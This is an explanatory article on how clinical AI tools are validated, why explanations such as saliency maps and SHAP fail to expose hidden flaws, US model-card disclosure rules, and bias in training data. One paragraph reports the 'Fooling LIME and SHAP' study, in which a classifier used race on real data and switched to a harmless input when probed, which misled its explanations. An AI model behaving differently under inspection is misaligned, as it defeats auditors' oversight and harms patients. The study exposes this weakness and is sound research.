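# Hidden flaws in clinical AI: why hospitals miss them and how developers can keep models valid

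## Clinical AI tools and what it means for one to be valid

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that developers build from the data of past patients and clinicians use to care for new ones. It may estimate a patient's risk, read a scan or draft a note. A company usually builds the model, the part that turns input into output, on records from a few hospitals and supplies it to many others, where the patients, equipment and staff habits may differ. The model can then make errors without anyone noticing, because a wrong risk estimate looks just like a right one.

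### Three kinds of tool

Risk scores have been in hospitals the longest. They run inside the electronic health record (EHR), the software where a hospital keeps patient data, and turn its entries into a number for each patient. The Epic Deterioration Index, from the US record company Epic Systems, is the most widely available score for spotting inpatients who are getting worse. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* (Cummings, Ansari and colleagues, 2021) reports that Epic trained it to predict death, transfer to intensive care or resuscitation, and that the software recalculates it every 15 minutes. A competing score, eCART, gives most weight to how much extra oxygen a patient needs, and also uses the patient's highest breathing rate and lowest blood pressure from the previous 24 hours. When a patient's score passes a threshold, staff may get an alert. *Early Warning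 Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) covered seven hospital campuses, and at four of them rapid response nurses received alerts on mobile devices.

An image classifier takes the pixels of a scan and returns a category or a probability, such as the chance that a hip X-ray shows a fracture. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, most of them for radiology, cardiology or neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

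A generative tool writes new text. Ambient documentation software, for example, records the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts the visit note. Other tools summarise a chart for the next nursing shift or draft a discharge summary. Most rely on a large language model, a system trained on a large amount of text to produce new text. There is no single recorded answer to compare the output with. Two good notes of one visit can differ in nearly every sentence, so a reviewer has to check the note against the recording or the chart for omissions and for things nobody said. The measures explained below suit risk scores and image classifiers much better than generated text.

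### Who builds them and how they reach a hospital

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI within the EHR in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Its definition covers any model that classifies patients or scores their risk, including fairly simple statistical ones. Many hospitals used models from more than one source. Among the users, 80% had models from their EHR supplier, 52% had models from another outside company, and 50% had built some themselves. The record system seems to matter a good deal, since 90% of hospitals with the market-leading EHR used predictive AI, compared with half of the rest. Membership of a hospital group mattered even more, with 86% of member hospitals using it, compared with 37% of independent ones.

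Generative tools came later and spread faster. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that 31.5% of hospitals in the 2024 survey had a generative tool integrated with the EHR, and another 24.7% planned to add one within a year. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that the integrated share was 61% a year later, or 77% counting tools that run outside the EHR. The 2025 survey puts predictive AI at 69%, which is not evidence of a fall from 71% because the questions and the treatment of "don't know" answers both changed. Hospitals used AI for ambient documentation (73%), predicting inpatients' risks (70%) and help in reading images (55%).

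Where hospitals get their AI tools depends on the task. Of the hospitals that use AI to help read images, 73% get it only from sources other than their EHR developer. Of those that use it for discharge summaries, 67% get it only from their EHR developer. About half of all hospitals that use AI report some self-developed tools, though Richwine and colleagues suspect that this mostly means adapting a commercial model, for instance by rewriting its instructions.

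Epic's way of supplying models to hospitals probably matters most, given its market share. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trains its predictive models on data from a small number of hospitals. It then offers them either ready-made or for "localisation", which means adapting the model with the customer's own data. For the second version of its sepsis model, Epic recommends localising on at least 35,000 hospital or emergency department encounters. A hospital with 10,000 admissions a year would need three and a half years of admissions to reach that number, or less time if it included emergency visits.

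### Training and labels

A developer builds a risk score or an image classifier from old cases, each with an answer attached, called its label. The label might be "fracture" for an X-ray or "moved to intensive care within 24 hours" for a set of vital signs. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers over thousands or millions of cases until its outputs come close to the labels. The finished model uses those numbers to estimate the answer for patients whose answer nobody knows yet.

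Labels can be unreliable, or can depend on how an outcome is defined. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a test in which seven expert radiologists checked the same 100 chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia, and all seven agreed on only 52. For deterioration, the label depends on which events are counted. Edelson and colleagues counted patients as deteriorating if they died on the ward or went straight from it to intensive care within 24 hours of a score. That definition leaves out patients whom the ward staff rescue in time and includes those moved to intensive care as a precaution. Another research group also counted calls to the rapid response team, which could make a score look more accurate than it is if clinicians could see the score when they decided to call.

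### One hospital with 10,000 admissions

Take a hospital that admits 10,000 patients a year, of whom 500 deteriorate. Its risk score alerts staff to 80% of the patients who deteriorate and stays silent for 90% of those who do not. Over a year the counts are these:

| | Patient deteriorates | Patient does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| No alert | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
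| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 400 of 500, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model leaves unflagged, here 8,550 of 9,500, or 90%. Both measures group patients by their eventual outcome, which a nurse looking at an alert does not know. The nurse needs the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the condition, which here is 400 of 1,350, or about 30%. About seven in ten alerts are false because stable patients outnumber deteriorating ones by 19 to one, so a 10% error rate among stable patients produces 950 false alerts. Accuracy is not a useful measure here, because the model classifies 89.5% of admissions correctly, while software that never gave an alert would classify 95% correctly.

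PPV also moves with the prevalence, the proportion of patients who have the condition:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Install the same score where 2% of patients deteriorate instead of 5%, hold sensitivity and specificity constant, and the PPV drops to 14%.

The invented hospital is close to a real one. Edelson and colleagues examined 362,926 admissions at Yale New Haven Health, a US hospital group, and 4.6% of the patients deteriorated. At its high-risk threshold, eCART flagged 76% of the patients who deteriorated and would have produced alerts for 12.9% of all admissions. Those counts give a PPV of 27% and a specificity of 90%. AgileMD, the company behind eCART, appears among the authors' affiliations. A lower threshold raised sensitivity to 84%, but a fifth of all admissions then triggered an alert and the PPV fell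 to 19%. The results also depend on the unit of counting. When each reading was counted separately, instead of each admission, eCART had a sensitivity of 42.5% and a specificity of 98.4% at the high-risk threshold, so a buyer comparing two brochures should check which unit each one uses.

A correct alert may still come too late. At the high-risk threshold, the median warning time was 11 hours for eCART and one hour for the Epic index. The Yale data also could not show how often staff already knew that the patient was in trouble.

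Whether 400 true alerts justify 950 false ones depends on how harmful a false alert is compared with a missed case. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) recommends a measure called net benefit, which weights false alerts by this relative harm and subtracts them from true ones. If clinicians would accept nine false alerts to catch one deteriorating patient, the 950 false alerts cancel about 106 of the true ones, leaving a net benefit equivalent to about 294 true alerts. If they would accept only two, the false alerts cancel 475, more than the 400 the model caught, and the hospital would do better with no alerts.

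The measures so far apply to a single threshold, while the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) covers all of them. It is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. The example hospital has 500 × 9,500, or 4.75 million, such pairs, and the AUROC is the share that the model ranks correctly. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Across the Yale campuses, the AUROC was 0.90 for eCART, 0.81 for the Epic index, and 0.83 for the National Early Warning Score, a points system that staff can work out without a computer.

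Developers often quote the AUROC, but on its own it is weak evidence that a model is useful, because it depends only on the order of the scores. The 2024 guidance gives the example of a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing every estimate by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but even the estimate for a woman at extreme risk would fall below any sensible threshold for cancer surgery.

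Such a change destroys calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which events occur. If the example hospital's model gives 1,000 patients a risk of 10%, about 100 of them should deteriorate. If only 50 do, the model overestimates risk, and staff get alerts about patients whose real risk is nearer 5%. Calibration can worsen without a fall in the AUROC. EuroSCORE, a model of death after heart surgery, predicted an average mortality of 5.6% in Britain and Ireland in 2001, when the real figure was 4.1%. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and the real figure was 2.8%. Its AUROC showed no steady decline during that period.

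### Valid for a use, a population and a period

Validation means testing a model on patients who played no part in its training. In internal validation, those patients come from the same population as the training data, often as a random portion the developer held back. This guards against overfitting, where a model has in effect memorised its training cases, but not against much else. One hip-fracture classifier had an AUROC of 0.78 on held-back X-rays. Its AUROC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared fracture and non-fracture images from patients of similar age, weight and pain. When they also matched the images on scanner and on how urgently the doctor had ordered them, it fell to 0.52, barely better than a coin toss. The internal test could not expose the problem because the held-back images came from the same scanners and reflected the same ordering habits as the training images.

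External validation tests a model on new patients, either from a later period (temporal validation) or from another place (geographic validation). Models usually perform worse on these patients. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a review of deep-learning models, the type behind most image classifiers. Most of the models did worse on external data, and almost a quarter of the studies reported a drop in performance of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

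Local validation tests a model on patients at the hospital that uses it or plans to. The hospital can use old records or do a silent run, in which the model processes live data but clinicians do not see its output. The Yale figures support local validation, since the Epic index had an AUROC of 0.86 at one campus and 0.73 at another in the same hospital group.

Researchers disagree about how much external validation is worth. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023) argues for the change in its title, objecting that external validation has become the de facto test before deployment while studies of real-world usefulness are rare. *From bedside to bench* (2026) still considers external validation essential for any tool meant for use outside the place that developed it. The papers differ more in tone than in substance, since the second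 also holds that no tool is ever fully validated and that testing must continue as patients and care change. For a hospital deciding whether to switch a model on, the local result is more relevant. External results from many sites show how widely performance varies, and therefore how little to trust an average.

Van Calster and colleagues (2023) explain why no model can be called valid without qualification. Patients differ between hospitals. In one study of ovarian tumours, 26% were malignant at specialist cancer centres and 10% elsewhere. Measurements also vary with the scanner, the laboratory kit or the person filling in the form, and both patients and measurements change over time. Even two tests at one institution can disagree. Researchers at the University of Michigan twice evaluated Epic's sepsis model at the same threshold, and Patel and colleagues list nearly identical AUROCs of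 0.63 and 0.62 but PPVs of 12% and 8%. Sepsis was rarer among the patients in the second evaluation (4.9% against 6.6%), which explains part of the gap. A hospital could check a more specific claim, such as "valid for warning of intensive care transfer or death within 24 hours, in adults on general wards, at these hospitals, between these dates".

It should also name the version of the model. Some models are fixed at release and give the same output for the same input until the developer replaces them. Others change after release because the developer retrains them on newer data, adjusts their predicted risks or adapts them for one customer. US device rules developed around fixed products. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, whereas AI-enabled devices are likely to change. A fixed model's predictions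 can stop fitting its patients, as EuroSCORE's did, and an update can introduce an error that the earlier version did not have. After an update, the old validation results describe a model that the hospital no longer uses, and the hospital may not know about the update unless the developer tells it.

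## What hospitals can and cannot learn about how a model works

A hospital that never hears about an update may know just as little about the version it first bought. Clinicians often call a model a black box when its users cannot follow how it gets from input to output. The term covers both models that are too complex for anyone to follow, including the people who built them, and models that users could follow if the developer did not keep them secret.

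### Complexity and secrecy

Most image classifiers are opaque because they are complex. ResNet-50, a standard network for sorting images, has about 25 million adjustable numbers. Anyone can download a trained copy and read all of them without learning much, because no single number stands for "fracture line" or "old scanner". Even the developer, who can rerun, probe and retrain the model, cannot tell from these numbers why one X-ray scored 80%.

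In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues describe Epic's first sepsis model as a penalised logistic regression. This kind of formula multiplies each entry from the record by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. A statistician who had the weights could explain it to a ward team in an afternoon, but the model was proprietary.

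Developers may also keep secret facts that are not in the software, such as whose records they used and how the model performed in tests. In August 2022, California's attorney general began asking hospitals how they address racial and ethnic disparities when using commercial decision tools. In a letter to federal regulators, the California Department of Justice (2026) reports that many hospitals relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was unbiased. Hospitals generally knew little about the vendor's modelling and said important information was hidden behind "proprietary walls". Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias.

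| What a hospital may want to know | What hides it | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Which patients the developer trained the model on | Secrecy | A description from the developer |
| Which recorded outcome served as the label | Secrecy | A description from the developer |
| How well the model works for patients over 80 | Secrecy, or nobody has checked | Test results for that subgroup |
| Whether an image classifier relies on the scanner type | Complexity | An experiment aimed at that question |
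| Why one patient scored 80% | Complexity, or secrecy if the formula is simple | The formula, or at best a partial explanation |

### Making a saliency map

Some models are too complex to understand directly, so researchers have built explanation methods that estimate which parts of the input most influenced a trained model's output. For scans, the result is usually a saliency map, a coloured overlay that marks the influential pixels.

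The simplest map uses the gradient. Suppose a classifier gives a chest X-ray a pneumonia score of 0.800. Software works backwards through the network to calculate, for each pixel, how fast the score would change if that pixel were slightly brighter. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the score to 0.802, the gradient there is 0.2. The software then usually drops the plus and minus signs and colours the pixels with the largest values. In symbols, the map's value at pixel *i* is |∂f/∂xᵢ|, where *f* is the score and *xᵢ* is the pixel's brightness.

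Raw gradient maps look speckled, so researchers have devised variants. SmoothGrad makes many copies of the scan with random noise added, produces a map for each copy and averages the maps. Integrated gradients fades the scan in from a blank image in small steps and adds up the gradients along the way. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals as it works back through the network, which gives sharper pictures. The variants can produce conflicting maps for the same scan and model, and a radiologist has no obvious way to tell which one to believe.

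Even an accurate heat map shows only which part of an image influenced the model's output. A bright patch over the lower left lung could mean that the model responds to fluid in the lung, to the outline of the heart or to a slight difference in exposure.

### Making a feature-attribution score

A risk score has named inputs, such as breathing rate, so an explanation can assign each input a share of the score. The best-known method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among the members of a team.

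A deterioration model might have only two inputs, oxygen need and breathing rate. The average patient's predicted risk is 5%, and one patient's is 30%. The software first feeds the model that patient's real oxygen need with breathing rates from other patients, and the average output is 15%. It then uses the patient's real breathing rate with oxygen values from other patients, and the average output is 10%.

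Oxygen need therefore adds 10 percentage points if it comes first (from 5% to 15%) and 20 if it comes second (from 10% to 30%). Its share is the average, 15 points. Breathing rate adds 5 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, so its share is 10. The two shares add up to 25 points, exactly the gap between this patient and the average one. With more inputs, the share of input *i* is

φᵢ = average over all orders of [output with the earlier inputs and *i* − output with the earlier inputs only]

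Twenty inputs have about 2.4 billion billion possible orders, so the software samples some of them or uses a faster calculation that suits the type of model.

Scores like these have one clear advantage over saliency maps: they show which input mattered by name. If "antibiotics ordered" had the largest share in a sepsis alert, a clinician could see that the model was partly repeating a doctor's existing suspicion. But the shares describe the model's arithmetic and do not show causes in the patient. The borrowed values can also create combinations that no real patient has.

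Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited those artificial combinations in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). They built a classifier that used race to decide about real people and switched to a harmless input whenever the data looked artificial. The explanations often pointed to the harmless input. Only a dishonest developer would do this on purpose, but a hospital usually gets its explanations from the company that sold it the model.

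### Planted flaws in X-ray models

To test whether an explanation exposes a model's flaw, researchers need a model with a flaw they already know about. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) made such models by planting shortcuts, which are cues that go with the right answer in the training data but have no medical connection to it. In a set of hand X-rays sorted by stage of bone growth, they pasted a hospital's "MGH" tag onto the images of children before puberty. Other versions used stripes or a blurred background as the shortcut, and the team repeated the work with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

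They then confirmed that each model had learned to rely on the tag. They took untagged images that the model had not classified as "pre-puberty", added the tag and counted how often the answer switched to "pre-puberty". They counted a model as flawed if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for any of the cues.

The researchers made saliency maps by four methods and measured how similar pairs of maps were. On their scale, unrelated images score close to 0, values of 0.5 to 0.7 mean moderate similarity, and anything above 0.75 is high. They first tested the easy case, where a user already suspects the tag and looks at tagged images. For the hand X-rays, the flawed model's maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. A map can therefore confirm a suspicion about a visible cue, but all four methods did poorly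 with the blurred background.

A hospital that has never thought about tags will find the flaw harder to detect, especially if it inspects only untagged images. The team simulated this by comparing the flawed model's maps of untagged hand X-rays with a normal model's. The similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation and between 0.35 and 0.39 for the other three methods. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not warn the user. The three lower values suggest that the maps did differ somewhat, so the conclusion is open to some dispute, but a hospital has no normal version of its model to compare with. It would see only one set of maps, which would look plausible.

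The maps also raised false alarms. The researchers gave tagged hand X-rays to a normal model that ignored the tag. Its maps still had a similarity of 0.46–0.61 with the ideal map of a model that relied on the tag, so a careful user could reject a sound model.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how Adebayo and colleagues measured success. Using a different measure, it found that explanations often contain information about a planted cue, but in a form that people tend not to notice. A radiologist looking at the overlay therefore gains little, though a developer could perhaps train software to detect this information.

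Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants who had no warning about planted cues gave flawed models a median rating of 4 when they saw only predictions, and 3 when they also saw any kind of explanation. The explanations made them more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the model. Among participants who were warned, only the group using a concept method gave a median rating below the midpoint, at 2. In this method, the user names a feature such as "tag" and the software measures how much the prediction depends on it, so it works only if the user already suspects the right feature.

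### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran a test closer to hospital practice than the one with dog photographs. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For every case, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. Their score was the share of these judgements that were correct, according to The Hospitalist.

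The clinicians assessed the first two cases without AI, which gave a baseline of 73.0%. They saw predictions from a reasonably accurate model in three of the next six cases and from a deliberately biased model in the other three. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to also see a heat map on the X-ray. The table gives the change from baseline in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
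|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). That range includes both no benefit and a moderate one. Even a recovery of 7.2 points would have left these clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an obviously biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age well outside the lungs, such as low bone density, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. Sarah Jabbour, the first author, said clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. The experiment was limited because each clinician met the biased model only three times and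 on paper. Staff who use a tool every day might come to notice that it flags pneumonia in all their oldest patients.

Later work on imaging gives little reason to expect more from heat maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) at low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad heat map as well. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction, and 88.5% with the heat map added, but the gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. Because the neurosurgeons always read the scans alone first, part of the gain with the prediction may also have come from seeing the scans a second time.

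Another of the eight studies tested counterfactual explanations, which are altered images that would have led the model to a different answer. The 118 non-expert participants understood and trusted these explanations more than two other kinds. Greater trust is a mixed result if the model is wrong.

### Better tests or simpler models

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that hospitals should not rely on explanations to judge individual predictions. They accept that explanation methods can help developers find faults and describe a model's general behaviour. For a single patient, however, someone has to interpret the heat map, and people tend to assume that the model uses the features a doctor would use. They compare models with paracetamol, which doctors trust because trials have shown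 that it works, even though researchers still debate how. They argue that trust in models should likewise depend on thorough validation on varied patients.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* allows a rough comparison between explanations and test results. In its experiment, 121 participants diagnosed patients with the help of an AI model. One group saw the model's performance figures, another saw how much each feature had contributed, and a third saw similar examples. Average sensitivity was between 0.60 and 0.62 in all three groups, compared with 0.10 when participants used a conventional prediction rule. The advice evidently helped a lot, and the kind of information shown with it made almost no difference to sensitivity. The result does not show what would have happened with a faulty model.

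Validation finds only the problems that the test data can expose, which is a good reply to Ghassemi and colleagues. The flawed hand X-ray model would have passed a test on images with the same hospital tags, just as the flawed hip-fracture classifier passed a test on held-back images. An explanation can suggest what to test next. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support* recommends looking at the most influential inputs across many patients. A surprisingly large role for race or length of stay could point to bias. It also recommends comparing the inputs behind correct and incorrect predictions, though it acknowledges that the two sets may overlap. This is work for a developer or a hospital's data team with time and many cases, so the experiments on individual clinicians are not evidence against it.

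Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants developers to restrict models from the start to a form that people can follow, such as a short list of rules or a points score, instead of explaining a black box or merely testing it. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019), she argues that an explanation that matched a complex model everywhere would be the model itself. Any simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs, and the user does not know which. 2HELPS2B, which Rudin helped to develop, estimates a patient's risk of a seizure by adding up points for six findings from the patient's brain-wave recording and history. A doctor can check every step and see at once if a finding is missing or wrong.

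*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives the best-known example of the benefit of a model that doctors can read. A model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia had learned that asthma lowers it. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals tended to send them straight to intensive care, where they got better treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma could have died. The model was a sum of separate terms, so doctors could find the one for asthma and remove it.

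Critics of this approach usually say that simple models are less accurate. Rudin answers that the difference is often negligible when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as laboratory results. The Yale comparison of deterioration scores partly supports both sides. The National Early Warning Score, which can be calculated by hand, did clearly worse than eCART but slightly better than the proprietary Epic index. Doctors devised the hand-calculated score without fitting it to the Yale data, so a simple model trained on similar records might well do better.

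Rudin's argument for interpretable models is harder to apply to scans, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Her group has built networks that compare parts of an image with stored examples, but a user still has to guess how the two parts are alike.

People may not catch errors even in a model they can read. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked thousands of online participants to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see a simple model's inner workings were better at predicting its output but worse at spotting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Estimating apartment prices is different from predicting sepsis, and a hospital's data team would study a formula for longer than an online participant does. Still, the finding suggests that a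 readable model needs validation as much as any other.

A hospital choosing between two risk scores with similar test results has good reason to take the readable one. For models that analyze scans, it will mostly have to rely on tests. In both cases, the hospital depends on the developer for the formula, the test results and a description of the patients used in the tests.

### What US rules made developers disclose

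The US government tried to reduce secrecy by certifying health record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, runs the programme. Certification is voluntary for software companies, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

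In January 2024 ONC published a rule called HTI-1, which set disclosure requirements for predictive tools in certified software. The rule broadly defines such a tool as technology that derives relationships from training data and then produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis (Crowell & Moring, *Taking a closer look at ONC's AI transparency regulations*, 2024).

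Companies had until 31 December 2024 to provide 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied. People in the field compared the result to a nutrition label and called it a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises the contents:

- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and patients
- its known risks and limits
- the data behind it
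- how the developer validated it and how well it performed
- how the developer would maintain and monitor it

The card also had to state whether the tool used certain demographic data, such as race. Users had to be able to open a plain-language version on screen or through a link, as HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains. A separate part of the rule required developers to apply risk management to their predictive tools.

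From such a card, a hospital could learn that a sepsis alert came from three city hospitals and that nobody had tested it on children. The hospital could not learn why the alert went off for one patient, because the rule addressed secrecy but not the complexity of the models. The rule also left out many products. It applied only to tools that the record company supplied with its software, not to tools bought separately from another company, even if their output appeared inside the record. Since most hospitals get their image-reading AI elsewhere, HTI-1 probably did little to inform them about those tools.

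### The removal of model cards

In December 2025, ONC proposed dropping the model card as part of a deregulatory rule called HTI-5. The proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final rule, which ONC released on 26 October 2026, removes only 14 and revises seven. The final rule still drops the model card. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists three duties that disappear: displaying the source attributes, managing the risks of predictive tools, and keeping the information and the risk practices up to date.

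The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for three amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. Nonalgorithmic gives the December date for the model-card changes. The old requirements apply until then, and companies can still choose to publish cards afterwards.

The proposal gave four reasons for removing the requirement, all of which the California Department of Justice quotes and disputes. First, most clinical users lack the time or training to use the attributes, and ONC had found no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had ever opened them. Second, the savings that ONC expected in 2024 had not appeared. Third, other technology companies in healthcare did not face the same requirement, which made oversight inconsistent. Fourth, removing the requirement would promote innovation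 by reducing the burden on developers. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC added in the final rule that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. The government estimates savings of $1.55 billion, but that figure covers all of HTI-5, so it is little guide to what the cards cost.

A large majority of the public comments on the removal opposed it. Some commenters pointed out that the cards were mainly for the committees that decide what to buy and the safety teams that later compare the tool's results with the vendor's promises, rather than for nurses on a night shift. California argued that if doctors find the cards hard to use, ONC should improve them. Its letter cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. It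 also mentions a settlement between the Texas attorney general and a healthcare AI developer over false claims to hospitals about its products.

Neither side has good evidence about how much hospitals use the cards. ONC's argument rests on a lack of public records, but hospitals have little reason to publish how often a purchasing committee opens a card. The coalition surveyed members of a group that promotes transparency about whether they valued it, not whether they had ever rejected a product because of a card. The requirement had also been in force for only a year when ONC proposed to end it, and many hospitals take longer than that to replace a system.

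The argument about the FDA is weaker. Many of the decision tools inside record software fall outside the agency's device review, as Nonalgorithmic notes, so FDA oversight cannot replace the model cards for those products. The EHR Association (2026), the software companies' trade group, welcomed HTI-5 in general terms in a statement that did not mention model cards. A hospital that wants the same information after December will have to ask for it, ideally in the purchase contract.

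### The evidence behind 1,357 cleared devices

Disclosure helps only if the developer has evidence to disclose. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for the clinical evidence behind every AI-enabled device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Lunde started from the FDA's list and a catalogue kept by the American College of Radiology, then searched a public trial register and a database of medical papers for each device.

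| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| A registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Posted trial results | 12 | 0.9% |
| A peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| A study of patient outcomes such as death, illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

Most of the studies (62%) were observational, with small, uniform patient groups and little subgroup analysis. Lunde blames poor financial incentives, the difficulty of running trials at several hospitals, and an approval route in which a company mainly shows that its device is similar to one already on the market.

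Twelve publications looks too low a count for all published research on these products. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (2021), found peer-reviewed evidence for 36 of 100 AI products on sale in Europe, so Lunde's search probably missed studies that did not name the device or link to a registered trial. Companies also run tests that they submit to the FDA but never publish. Some devices, such as image-sharpening software, may not need a trial that measures deaths.

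The figure of three is harder to explain away, because a company with a successful trial on patient outcomes would want to advertise it. Vendors will often give a hospital accuracy figures if asked, but they usually have no study of whether patients did better after other hospitals installed the product.

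## How bias in training data becomes error in patient care

Vendors often report a model's accuracy as an average over all patients, which can hide a group for whom the model works badly. In the example hospital with 10,000 admissions, the risk score flagged 400 of the 500 patients who deteriorated, a sensitivity of 80%. Suppose that 50 of the 500 belong to a subgroup whose results the hospital could measure separately, such as patients over 80.

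| | Deteriorate | Flagged | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup | 50 | 31 | 19 | 62% |
| Everyone else | 450 | 369 | 81 | 82% |
| All patients | 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% |

The score misses 38% of the subgroup and 18% of everyone else, but the bottom row doesn't show this difference. Even if the score missed all 50 patients in the subgroup, its overall sensitivity would still be 74%. Reporting results separately for each group helps, though the estimates are imprecise for small groups. With 50 patients, the 95% confidence interval around 62% runs from about 48% to 74%, so a year of data would show that a gap exists but not how large it is.

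Such gaps often start in the training data. The data may include too few patients from some groups, or the label may be a poor substitute for what the hospital wants to know. Some measurements are less accurate for certain patients. A model may also learn a shortcut instead of signs of the disease.

### Too few patients of one kind

Training reduces a model's total error over all its cases, so a small group has little influence on the result. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the cases. If a change to the model lowers the error rate by one percentage point for the other 90% but raises it by five points for this group, the overall rate still falls by 0.4 points, so training will tend to keep the change.

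Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, looked for gaps of this kind. They trained image classifiers on each of three public collections of chest X-rays and on all three combined (707,626 images from 129,819 patients). They counted how often a classifier labelled an ill patient "no finding". If a hospital used the classifier to decide whom to see first, those patients would go to the back of the queue.

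Only the collection from Boston recorded race and insurance. In it, the classifier underdiagnosed women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid (US public insurance, mostly for people with low incomes) more often than others. Only 2.2% of the images were from patients under 20, 6.4% from Hispanic patients and 9.0% from Medicaid patients. All the underdiagnosed groups also had fewer false alarms, so the classifier's errors were skewed towards labelling them healthy rather than being more frequent in both directions.

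Small sample sizes explain only part of this. Women appeared in 48% of the Boston images, yet the model still performed worse for them than for men. Among groups defined by two characteristics, such as race and sex, it did not consistently perform worst for the smallest. The labels may have contributed to the errors, because software extracted them from radiologists' reports, and doctors also underdiagnose some of these groups. The results also depend on the measure used. When the researchers measured how often a "no finding" result was wrong, the error rate was lower for women than for men. It was also lower for younger patients than for older ones, partly because serious disease is rarer in the young.

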